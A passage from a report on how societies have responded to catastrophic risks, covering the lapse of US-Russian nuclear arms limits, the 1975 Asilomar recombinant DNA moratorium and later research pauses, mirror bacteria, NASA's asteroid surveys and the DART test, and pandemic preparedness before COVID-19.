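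A week later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Informal restraint has worked for a while before. SALT I expired in 1977, and its successor, SALT II, never took effect because the US Senate did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries broadly kept to the two agreements anyway until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. But without inspections or data exchanges, each side must now monitor the other with satellites and other intelligence.

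The Federation of American Scientists calculates that both countries could nearly double their deployed forces if they fully loaded every missile and bomber, though it considers this very unlikely. The United States could load its bombers within days or weeks because it already stores hundreds of weapons at bomber bases. Adding warheads to submarines would take many months.

Nuclear arms limits were easier to reverse than the phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs. Once a factory had stopped making CFCs and its customers had switched to something else, few people had a reason to go back, and the Montreal Protocol has no end date. Under the nuclear treaties, the United States and Russia kept their expertise and thousands of spare warheads. Replacing New START would have required a new agreement and 67 votes in the US Senate, while letting it expire required no action. Treaties without an end date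 can also end, as the ABM and INF treaties did after the United States withdrew from them.

The world total is now about 12,187 warheads, 83% below its peak, but it is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they retired earlier. The number available to armed forces rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China has about 620 warheads, a number no treaty has ever capped, and is adding to them faster than any other country. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of the US or Russian military stockpile. France announced in March 2026 that it would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has.

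Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members made permanent in 1995, is under strain. In May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Many members without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear states have not kept their promise to disarm.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In it the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

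Trump, Xi and Putin set no limits and no date for the talks. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports a possible change in China's position, because Xi did not repeat its usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump said the same day that China had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons in exchange for stopping its own build-up, and that this would be hard for him.

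Earlier dialogues ended over other disputes. The United States broke off talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Chinese and American officials met in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because the United States was selling arms to Taiwan.

The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has been followed by both arms control and war. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on it in November 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

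## The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The halt ended seven months later at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, where scientists drew up safety rules that the US government adopted in stricter form in 1976. The case is good evidence that scientists can halt their own research, but much weaker evidence that the halt prevented a disaster, because the feared hazards never appeared.

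### Tumour genes and gut bacteria

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Maxine Singer described the usual steps in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). Enzymes cut the DNA, often leaving short "sticky" ends. Pieces with matching ends pair up, and another enzyme seals the join. One piece is usually a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies the foreign gene every time it divides. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, Cohen describes using this method to put toad genes into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Drug companies later used it to make human insulin.

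Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, built one of the first recombinant molecules. It included DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. In 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the work at a course in New York, and Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, called Berg to object. The DNA was to go into *E. coli*, which lives in the human intestine, and Pollack worried that bacteria carrying tumour genes might escape, settle in people and spread cancer. Berg was annoyed at first, but after talking to colleagues he could not say that the risk was zero, and he paused the work.

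Accounts differ on whether Berg had intended to put the molecules into bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that he had not planned to do so deliberately, while Singer wrote in 1975 that this was the logical next step. There was some reassurance in the fact that SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines and millions of people had received it in the 1950s without any apparent illness. But nobody had tested a gut bacterium that carried its genes.

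### From a letter to a halt

Berg's method was so laborious that few laboratories could have copied it. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier one at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. The participants voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the conference, wrote that scientists might create new kinds of viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and asked for a committee to study the problem. *Science* published their letter that September, and it can reasonably be considered the first public warning.

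The Academy turned to Berg, who formed the committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to self-replicating DNA, as Berg had done. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

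Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the biologists' moratorium to 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. But the physicists continued their research in secret, whereas the biologists announced the danger and stopped work.

Roughly 150 scientists came to Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. According to Katja Grace's case study, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), the organisers doubted until the end that the meeting would agree on anything. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed anyone. His talk frightened many of the scientists into accepting restrictions. The next day the participants insisted on a vote, which the organisers had hoped to avoid, and overwhelmingly backed the proposed rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter,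 and Stanley Cohen voted against them. Cohen later said that people had been afraid to disagree, so the vote may exaggerate the consensus.

### Matching containment to risk

The participants had almost no data on the hazards. They agreed that most research should resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. Precautions would be strict at first and change as evidence came in. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) described two kinds of containment. Physical containment, such as filters and airlocks, keeps organisms inside the laboratory, while biological containment uses bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside it.

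The participants sorted experiments into four levels of risk. The lowest level, which included joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature, required only ordinary precautions, such as lab coats and a ban on eating and smoking. The highest level covered experiments with organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage. It required weakened host organisms that had passed rigorous tests, and a laboratory with airlocks and negative air pressure, where workers showered on leaving. The participants agreed that a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, should be postponed.

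The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work in the field, issued its own guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar rules, according to the abstract of *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*, the experiment Pollack had feared, required either the most secure type of laboratory and a specially weakened strain, or a slightly less secure laboratory and a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an animal-tested strain for approval.

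In the weakened strains, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. If a worker swallowed a few thousand, almost certainly none would survive. But a ten-litre culture can hold about ten trillion bacteria, of which 100,000 would survive (10¹³ × 10⁻⁸). Limiting quantities therefore made sense too, and NIH set a maximum of ten litres for recombinants known to make harmful products.

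The response lag was less than three years, compared with 13 for the ozone layer. However, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted, the original guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported. Four other federal agencies had adopted them by January 1977. Members of Congress proposed laws covering everyone, but none passed.

### Why scientists complied

The field was small, and the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that this made a voluntary consensus easier than it would be today. The people asking for the halt were leaders of the field who were giving up their own experiments. They kept the list of deferred experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and promised a conference within months.

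Common funders mattered more for the guidelines than for the 1974 moratorium. NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the guidelines, but nobody enforced the moratorium. Scientists had little to gain by cheating anyway, because academics get credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed them. A laboratory that complied while a rival cheated might lose a discovery, a much smaller loss than the one the American and Soviet governments feared in 1946.

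Few companies had money at stake in 1974. Genentech, the first firm built on gene splicing, opened two years later. Berg believes Congress lost interest in banning the research once companies saw profits ahead. According to Grace, companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, though many people had expected them to ignore the rules. They could afford good laboratories and had strong incentives to comply. But competition caused trouble at the University of California, San Francisco, where researchers racing to clone the rat insulin gene in 1977 used a plasmid that NIH had not yet approved.

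### Was it a false alarm?

Within a few years, scientists had made huge numbers of recombinant organisms without serious harm. NIH relaxed its rules, and by 1995 most of the experiments needed no special permission and good high schools were teaching some of them. Grace concludes that the dangers were almost non-existent.

The halt may still have been justified. Many who supported it thought disaster was unlikely, but a small chance of a very large loss can justify a modest precaution. Suppose the experiments had a one-in-10,000 chance of starting an epidemic that killed ten million people. The expected loss would be 1,000 lives. A seven-month delay to a few kinds of experiment seems minor by comparison, though it may have delayed some medicines. Scientists still disagree about whether the people at Asilomar should have known that the risk was so small.

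It is unclear whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their makers thought. Grace also points out that halving the chance of an escape would do little good against an organism able to destroy civilisation. If escapes happened about once a month, the precaution would delay the first one by roughly a month.

The people making the decisions were not neutral either. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Most of those at Asilomar wanted the research to continue and hoped to keep politicians from regulating it. They accepted a short pause, but it is much less certain that such thin evidence would have persuaded them to accept a permanent ban.

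### Weapons and ethics

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the opening that the conference would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. The historian Sheldon Krimsky criticised this narrow scope. Berg and Baltimore replied that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions that evidence could eventually settle. They may be right, since a similar process for stem-cell research failed when the dispute turned out to be about values. But because of its narrow scope, Asilomar offers little guidance on the questions it left out.

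The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

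Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to make plague and anthrax bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the kind of work Berg's committee had wanted to stop. Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons, but the Soviet Union evidently thought the new techniques were worth a large effort.

Berg said the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and a debate at Asilomar would hardly have stopped a government willing to break a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention faced a much harder problem than the moratorium, because a weapons laboratory gains from its results without publishing them.

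### Later pauses

Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. The 2012 pause in bird flu research nearly fits this definition. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and later extended the pause to a year. Unlike Berg, the two teams had already done their experiments when they stopped, and journals published the results during the pause.

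In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause applied only to federally funded work. The government lifted it in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such proposals. In May 2025, President Trump again ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

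Restraint failed with gene-edited babies. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to edit human embryos for pregnancy before scientists had resolved the safety problems and society had reached broad agreement. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The summit's statement carried no penalty, and the tools were so cheap and widespread that one determined scientist with a small team could defy it.

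Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, this time with biological weapons on the agenda. Marken, who helped run one of the meeting's five themes, argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 approach equated physical containment with safety. That does not work for organisms that scientists mean to release, such as engineered crops or microbes that clean up pollution. The 1976 guidelines had avoided the problem by forbidding deliberate release.

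### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Tom Ireland explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that human antibodies might not work against it, and that the viruses and microbes that normally attack bacteria might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop it.

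Scientists raised the danger of mirror life as early as 1992, but the United States, China and the European Union were still funding projects on it decades later. In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) said that nobody should build mirror organisms unless new evidence showed them to be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, had started work towards a mirror cell and then given it up.

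These scientists are acting much earlier than Berg did. The experiments discussed at Asilomar were already possible, and Grace found no sign that anyone there prepared for dangers more than 15 years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that mirror life might be possible in 10 to 30 years. Stopping now would also disrupt little research, because Ireland knows of no group still trying to make a mirror organism.

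Related research is harder to restrict. Mirror-image proteins last longer in the body and could make useful drugs, and other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Together, the two fields could supply most of what is needed to make a mirror cell. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, and that further progress could let more people attempt it. The board can only advise governments. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists want a ban or at least heavy restrictions. They still have to decide which experiments to stop before a complete mirror cell is within reach.

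## Asteroid surveys and planetary defence

Some asteroids cross the Earth's path. Astronomers can spot a dangerous one years or decades ahead, and a spacecraft might then push it off course. Nobody has to give up a product or a weapon to prevent an impact, so this should be the easiest of the seven threats to act on. NASA has found about 95% of the nearby asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation. Congress also set NASA a 2020 deadline to find 90% of those that could devastate a region, but it has still found fewer than half.

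### How often asteroids hit

| Diameter | Typical damage | Average interval between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Explodes in the air, breaking windows and injuring people | Several decades |
| 140 m | Destroys a city or devastates a region | 11,000–25,000 years |
| 1 km | Devastates an area the size of a country and may cause crop failures worldwide | About 500,000 years |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | About 100 million years |

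Scientists estimate these intervals from craters on the Earth and Moon and from the number of asteroids in nearby orbits. To estimate the interval for objects larger than 140 m, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the orbits of five million asteroids for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, so each asteroid had a yearly chance of about 4 in a billion. They believe about 22,800 such asteroids exist, which implies 0.000091 impacts a year, or about one every 11,000 years. Three hits is a small sample, and two other recent studies put the interval at about 25,000 years.

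An asteroid of 1 or 2 km would do most of its killing indirectly. According to ATLAS's *The Danger from Asteroid Impact*, debris and smoke could darken the sky for several years, and the resulting famine would kill about a hundred times as many people as the impact itself. (ATLAS is a network of telescopes that searches for asteroids.)

### Expected deaths per year

A very rare disaster can justify steady spending if it would kill enough people. If an asteroid killed a quarter of the world's 8 billion people once every 500,000 years, the average toll would be 4,000 deaths a year (2 billion ÷ 500,000). A survey that found 90% of such asteroids would save an average of 1,800 lives a year if governments could deflect half of those on a collision course (4,000 × 0.9 × 0.5). NASA spent about $4 million a year on its search in the 2000s, or about $2,200 per life, before the cost of any deflection.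 American regulators often accept costs of several million dollars per life saved.

Published estimates of the danger are lower, but not by enough to change the conclusion. A NASA study in 2003 put the original risk at about 1,300 deaths a year. It projected that the search would reduce this to about 150 by 2008, and the US National Research Council's 2010 estimate was 91, according to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* compares the figure of 91 with three to seven deaths a year from shark attacks and 36,000 from earthquakes.

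The risk fell because astronomers found most of the large asteroids and calculated that none was about to hit. They have not yet had to stop one, so the search has probably saved nobody. It is valuable because there is a small chance that it will find an asteroid on a collision course. Nugent and colleagues also warn that average annual deaths are a misleading measure of the danger, since almost every year has no deaths and one year might have billions.

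### From the dinosaurs to Spaceguard

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported unusually large amounts of iridium in a layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. The team proposed that an asteroid about 10 km wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block sunlight and stop plants from growing. Astronomers had estimated how often asteroids hit the Earth since at least the 1940s, but the Alvarez paper explained how an impact could kill most life, so 1980 is a reasonable date for the first credible public warning.

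In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed within 700,000 km of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. The next year Congress asked NASA for a study. *The Spaceguard Survey*, NASA's 1992 report, found that a nearly complete census of large asteroids would take several centuries at the existing rate. It proposed an international network of six telescopes that could finish the census in about 25 years. The network would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but Congress did not fund it.

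In July 1994 more than 20 pieces of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. That week a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find kilometre-sized objects within ten years. In 1998 NASA adopted a goal of finding 90% of them by the end of 2008. It doubled its search budget to $3 million a year but refused to build a dedicated two-metre telescope, telling Congress that upgrades to existing telescopes would be enough.

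NASA met the goal around 2010, about two years late. In 2011, data from an infrared space telescope confirmed that NASA had passed 90% (Astronomy's *NASA space telescope finds fewer mid-size range asteroids near Earth* (2011)). By August 2025 astronomers knew of 874 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, with about 50 left to find (NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025)).

The search cost about $50 million over 12 years, roughly what the Spaceguard telescopes would have cost just to build. NASA was right that it could manage without them, but it was also lucky, because much of the search's success came from sensitive digital cameras that the US Air Force had paid for to track satellites.

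### The missed deadline

In December 2004 astronomers estimated a 2.7% chance that Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 m wide, would hit the Earth in 2029, but they soon ruled out an impact that year. A year later, Congress passed a law requiring NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 m wide by the end of 2020.

Congress provided no money for NASA to meet the survey goal. In 2009 the National Research Council reported that the administration had not requested any new funds either, and that existing surveys could not meet the goal. By the deadline, NASA had found about 40% of the asteroids it was meant to look for, roughly 50 percentage points short of the target. The exact shortfall is uncertain because nobody knows how many of these asteroids exist. Nugent and colleagues cite estimates that astronomers had found between 38% and 55% of them by 2023.

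In August 2025, NASA counted 11,373 known near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across and estimated that about 14,000 remained to be found, which put the share found at 45%. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, still put it at about 40%, according to The Washington Times (2026). Reaching 90% would take about 11,500 more discoveries. Ground-based telescopes typically find about 500 a year, and at that rate NASA would reach 90% in the late 2040s.

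### What moved the money

The table shows NASA's spending on finding asteroids and defending against them. Most of the figures come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). Casey Dreier works for The Planetary Society, which lobbies for space exploration.

| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2009 | 3–5 a year | Searches with existing telescopes |
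| 2010, 2011 | 5.8, 7.8 | |
| 2012, 2013 | 20.4, 20.5 | Plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014, 2015 | 40.5, 40 | Plan to bring a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2016, 2017, 2018 | 50, 60, 76 | Early work on the DART deflection test |
| 2019 | 157 | Building DART |
| 2020–2022 | About 150 a year planned | DART, then a new space telescope |
| 2023 | 137.8 | Cuts to the telescope |
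| 2024 | 296.7 | Building the telescope |

For years NASA spent less on the asteroid search than on travel for its headquarters staff. The case for searching did not change between 2005 and 2019, so Dreier looked for political explanations for changes in funding. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and chose an asteroid as the new destination, which gave NASA a reason to look for suitable ones. In the same budget, the administration asked for five times as much money for the search. Search funding next doubled with the plan to move an asteroid. Congress began paying for DART before NASA had formally proposed the mission, probably because the Maryland laboratory that would build it had no other planetary mission coming up.

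Dreier's evidence about Congress is circumstantial, but NASA's budget requests explicitly linked the asteroid search to human spaceflight. The search was also set back when plans for human spaceflight changed. In 2022 and 2023, when human spaceflight was again aimed at the Moon, NASA cut the telescope's budget to pay for unrelated exploration projects (Dreier 2023).

The asteroid that exploded high above the Chelyabinsk region of Russia on 15 February 2013 is the best test of whether a warning event increases funding. It was about 20 m wide and released roughly 30 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody had seen it coming, because it approached from the direction of the Sun. About 1,500 people needed medical treatment, mostly for cuts from broken glass, but nobody died. NASA's planetary defence budget doubled the following year, but Dreier points out that the White House had settled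 on the increase before the explosion.

The 2013 Chelyabinsk meteor helped diplomats working on planetary defence. Later that year, the UN General Assembly welcomed plans for an International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories, and for a group of space agencies to advise on deflection.

### From NEOCam to NEO Surveyor

Many asteroids are as dark as coal, so they are hard to see in visible light. But sunlight warms them, and they glow in the infrared. The atmosphere blocks much of that glow, so an infrared telescope works best in space, where it can also point closer to the Sun.

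Amy Mainzer, then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, first proposed NEOCam, a space telescope for finding near-Earth asteroids, in the mid-2000s. NASA considered it several times in a competition for scientific missions but never selected it, because its main purpose was protection and NASA expected more science from the competing missions. In 2019 NASA took it out of the competition and made it a planetary defence project, now called NEO Surveyor. At the time NASA expected it to launch in 2025 and cost about $500–600 million.

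The cuts of 2022 and 2023 delayed the launch by about two years. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2026 that NASA had committed to launching by June 2028, at a total cost of $1.6 billion. NASA has kept to both figures since setting them in December 2022, but the project has little money in reserve, and faulty detectors and delays at a test facility have used up some of the spare time in its schedule. In October 2026 NASA finished the telescope's largest part, a sunshade covered in solar cells that will keep the instrument cold (NASA (2026)). When NASA hired SpaceX in 2025 to launch the telescope, it said the launch might take place as early as September 2027.

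Even a successful mission will not quickly meet the 2005 goal of finding 90% of asteroids larger than 140 m. According to GAO, the telescope is meant to find at least two-thirds of them in a five-year mission. If it launches in June 2028, those five years will end 13 years after the goal's deadline.

Congress now gives the project more than NASA asks for. NASA requested $266.3 million for 2026 and Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. A House committee has backed at least $283.7 million for 2027 (SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). Planetary defence spending may fall sharply once NASA has built the telescope. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) projected $346 million for 2027 and $81 million for 2028.

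### The DART test

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART (the Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 m wide that posed no danger to Earth. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit, which had taken 11 hours 55 minutes. The mission team expected the impact to shorten the orbit by about 10 minutes and had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Astronomers measured a reduction of 33 minutes.

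The DART test worked so well because the impact threw rock back the way the spacecraft had come, which pushed Dimorphos the other way, as exhaust pushes a rocket. If the spacecraft had simply stuck to the asteroid, it would have changed the asteroid's speed by mv/M, where m and v are the spacecraft's mass and speed and M is the asteroid's mass. This comes to about 0.8 millimetres per second (580 kg × 6,100 m/s ÷ 4.3 billion kg). The measured change was 2.6 millimetres per second, about three times as much.

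Finding asteroids early is very important because such a small push takes a long time to work. Changing an asteroid's speed also changes how long it takes to circle the Sun, so the gap between the asteroid and where it would have been grows at about three times the change in speed. For a change of 2.6 millimetres per second, the gap grows by about 250 km a year, so moving an asteroid like Dimorphos by 6,400 km, the radius of the Earth, would take about 26 years. A heavier spacecraft or several launches would shorten this.

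DART cost about $325 million. NASA has no second spacecraft ready, and building one would take years. Officials told a scientific meeting in February 2026 that there was currently no way to deflect an asteroid.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In late December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 m wide and big enough to destroy a city. Astronomers soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The chance passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week.

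The rise came from better observations, not a mistake. Astronomers know a newly found asteroid's orbit only roughly, so they calculate a long strip of places where it could be on the day of the possible impact. If the strip is 1.2 million km long and the Earth, almost 13,000 km wide, lies across it, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 km and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to nearly zero.

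Astronomers calculated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit the Moon instead of the Earth, with a probability that reached 4.3% (Parolari, 2026, *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*). In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out an impact on either body for at least a hundred years (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*).

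The warning system worked as planned, and governments had almost eight years' notice. But the asteroid had made its closest approach two days before anyone detected it. If it had been on course to hit the Earth on that pass, there would have been no warning. At 60 m, it is also too small to be covered by either official search goal.

### Was the response a success?

There is a good case that NASA's 1998 goal for finding kilometre-sized asteroids was an adequate response to the threat. These asteroids accounted for most of the expected deaths from impacts, and NASA has found nearly all of them at low cost. Governments began this work before an asteroid had killed anyone in modern times, relying on old craters and probability estimates, and few of the other cases in this report depended so fully on foresight.

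But the response was slow, even though no one had a stake in blocking it. An official search goal came 18 years after the Alvarez paper, and a law came after 25. The Montreal Protocol took only 13 years, though it needed a treaty and industry's consent. The asteroid search needed neither, because the United States could pay for it alone. Yet for most of that time no one powerful wanted the search for its own sake, partly because people find it hard to worry about events this rare.

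The delay carried little risk, though. The chance that a kilometre-sized asteroid would hit between 1980 and 1998 was about 1 in 28,000. For asteroids above 140 m, the chance of an impact during a 20-year delay is about 0.2% by Nugent's figures, or roughly half that if only undiscovered asteroids count. The slow start is therefore easier to excuse than the delays on ozone and climate change, where the danger grew while governments waited.

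## Pandemic preparedness before COVID-19

Scientists warned for decades that a new respiratory virus could cause a pandemic, and governments rehearsed for one several times. COVID-19 appeared in late 2019 and led to about 22 million excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024). The United States and Britain did badly, although a well-known index had rated them the two best-prepared countries. But research that began before the pandemic helped scientists develop vaccines within a year.

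### From SARS to swine flu

The US Institute of Medicine warned in 1992 that new infectious diseases would keep emerging and that travel would spread them. This can be considered the first credible public warning. Ten years later a new coronavirus, SARS, spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries, infecting about 8,100 people and killing 774. Health workers stopped it by isolating patients, which worked because people with SARS rarely infected anyone before they felt ill.

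In 2005 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) responded to the warning from SARS by revising the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that requires countries to report dangerous outbreaks and maintain basic capacities such as laboratories and disease surveillance. That makes the response lag 13 years, about the same as for the ozone layer. But the regulations carry no penalties, and by 2014 only about a third of countries said they had the required capacities.

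Scientists had also identified a likely source of the next threat. In 2007 Vincent Cheng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong warned that the many SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the habit of eating wild mammals in southern China, were a "time bomb". The virus that causes COVID-19 belongs to the same group of viruses. Scientists still dispute whether it reached people through animals or through a laboratory accident, a risk that led to the 2014 pause in US research funding.

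The H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic of 2009 turned out to be mild, killing perhaps 284,000 people, and some politicians accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. A review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing. But its report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), concluded that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" or any similar emergency, as reported in Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*.

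Governments followed some of the committee's advice at once, agreeing in 2011 on a system for sharing flu viruses and the vaccines that companies make from them. WHO did not get the emergency fund the committee had asked for until 2015, after Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people, mostly in West Africa. Five years after the swine flu outbreak, Fineberg said that preparedness had improved but was still "not adequate" (CIDRAP's *Fineberg*).

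### Rehearsals in Britain and the United States

In October 2016 more than 950 people from British government departments, health services and local agencies took part in Exercise Cygnus. It simulated the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. (By June 2023 the UK had recorded about 226,000 deaths involving COVID-19.) The UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 lessons, several about capacity shortages in hospitals, social care and mortuaries.

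The full report stayed out of public view until somebody leaked it in 2020. But a month after the exercise, England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, told a conference in Qatar that "we could not cope with the excess bodies", according to the New Statesman.

Ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017 to act on the lessons. Its officials drafted an emergency law that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the board's April 2017 work plan left out work ministers had requested in February, namely a study of keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for different kinds of pandemic, and a look at more radical ways to slow a virus. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Evidence at the inquiry's hearings suggested that officials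 had finished work on only 8 of the 22 lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, tourists carried a new flu virus out of China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. The United States passed that number of COVID-19 deaths in May 2021. Participants were unsure which federal agency was responsible for what, and found that the government lacked the money for a severe pandemic. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reports that the Trump administration did little about the lessons. It had little time, though. The final version, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, the month in which the United States found its first case. (HHS is the US health department.)

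In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by WHO and the World Bank, published its first annual report, *A World at Risk* (2019). It warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. Its new recommendations came three months before the COVID-19 outbreak, far too late to help. The board also reviewed earlier recommendations and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019) quotes the board's description of "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments make an effort during a crisis and forget about it afterwards.

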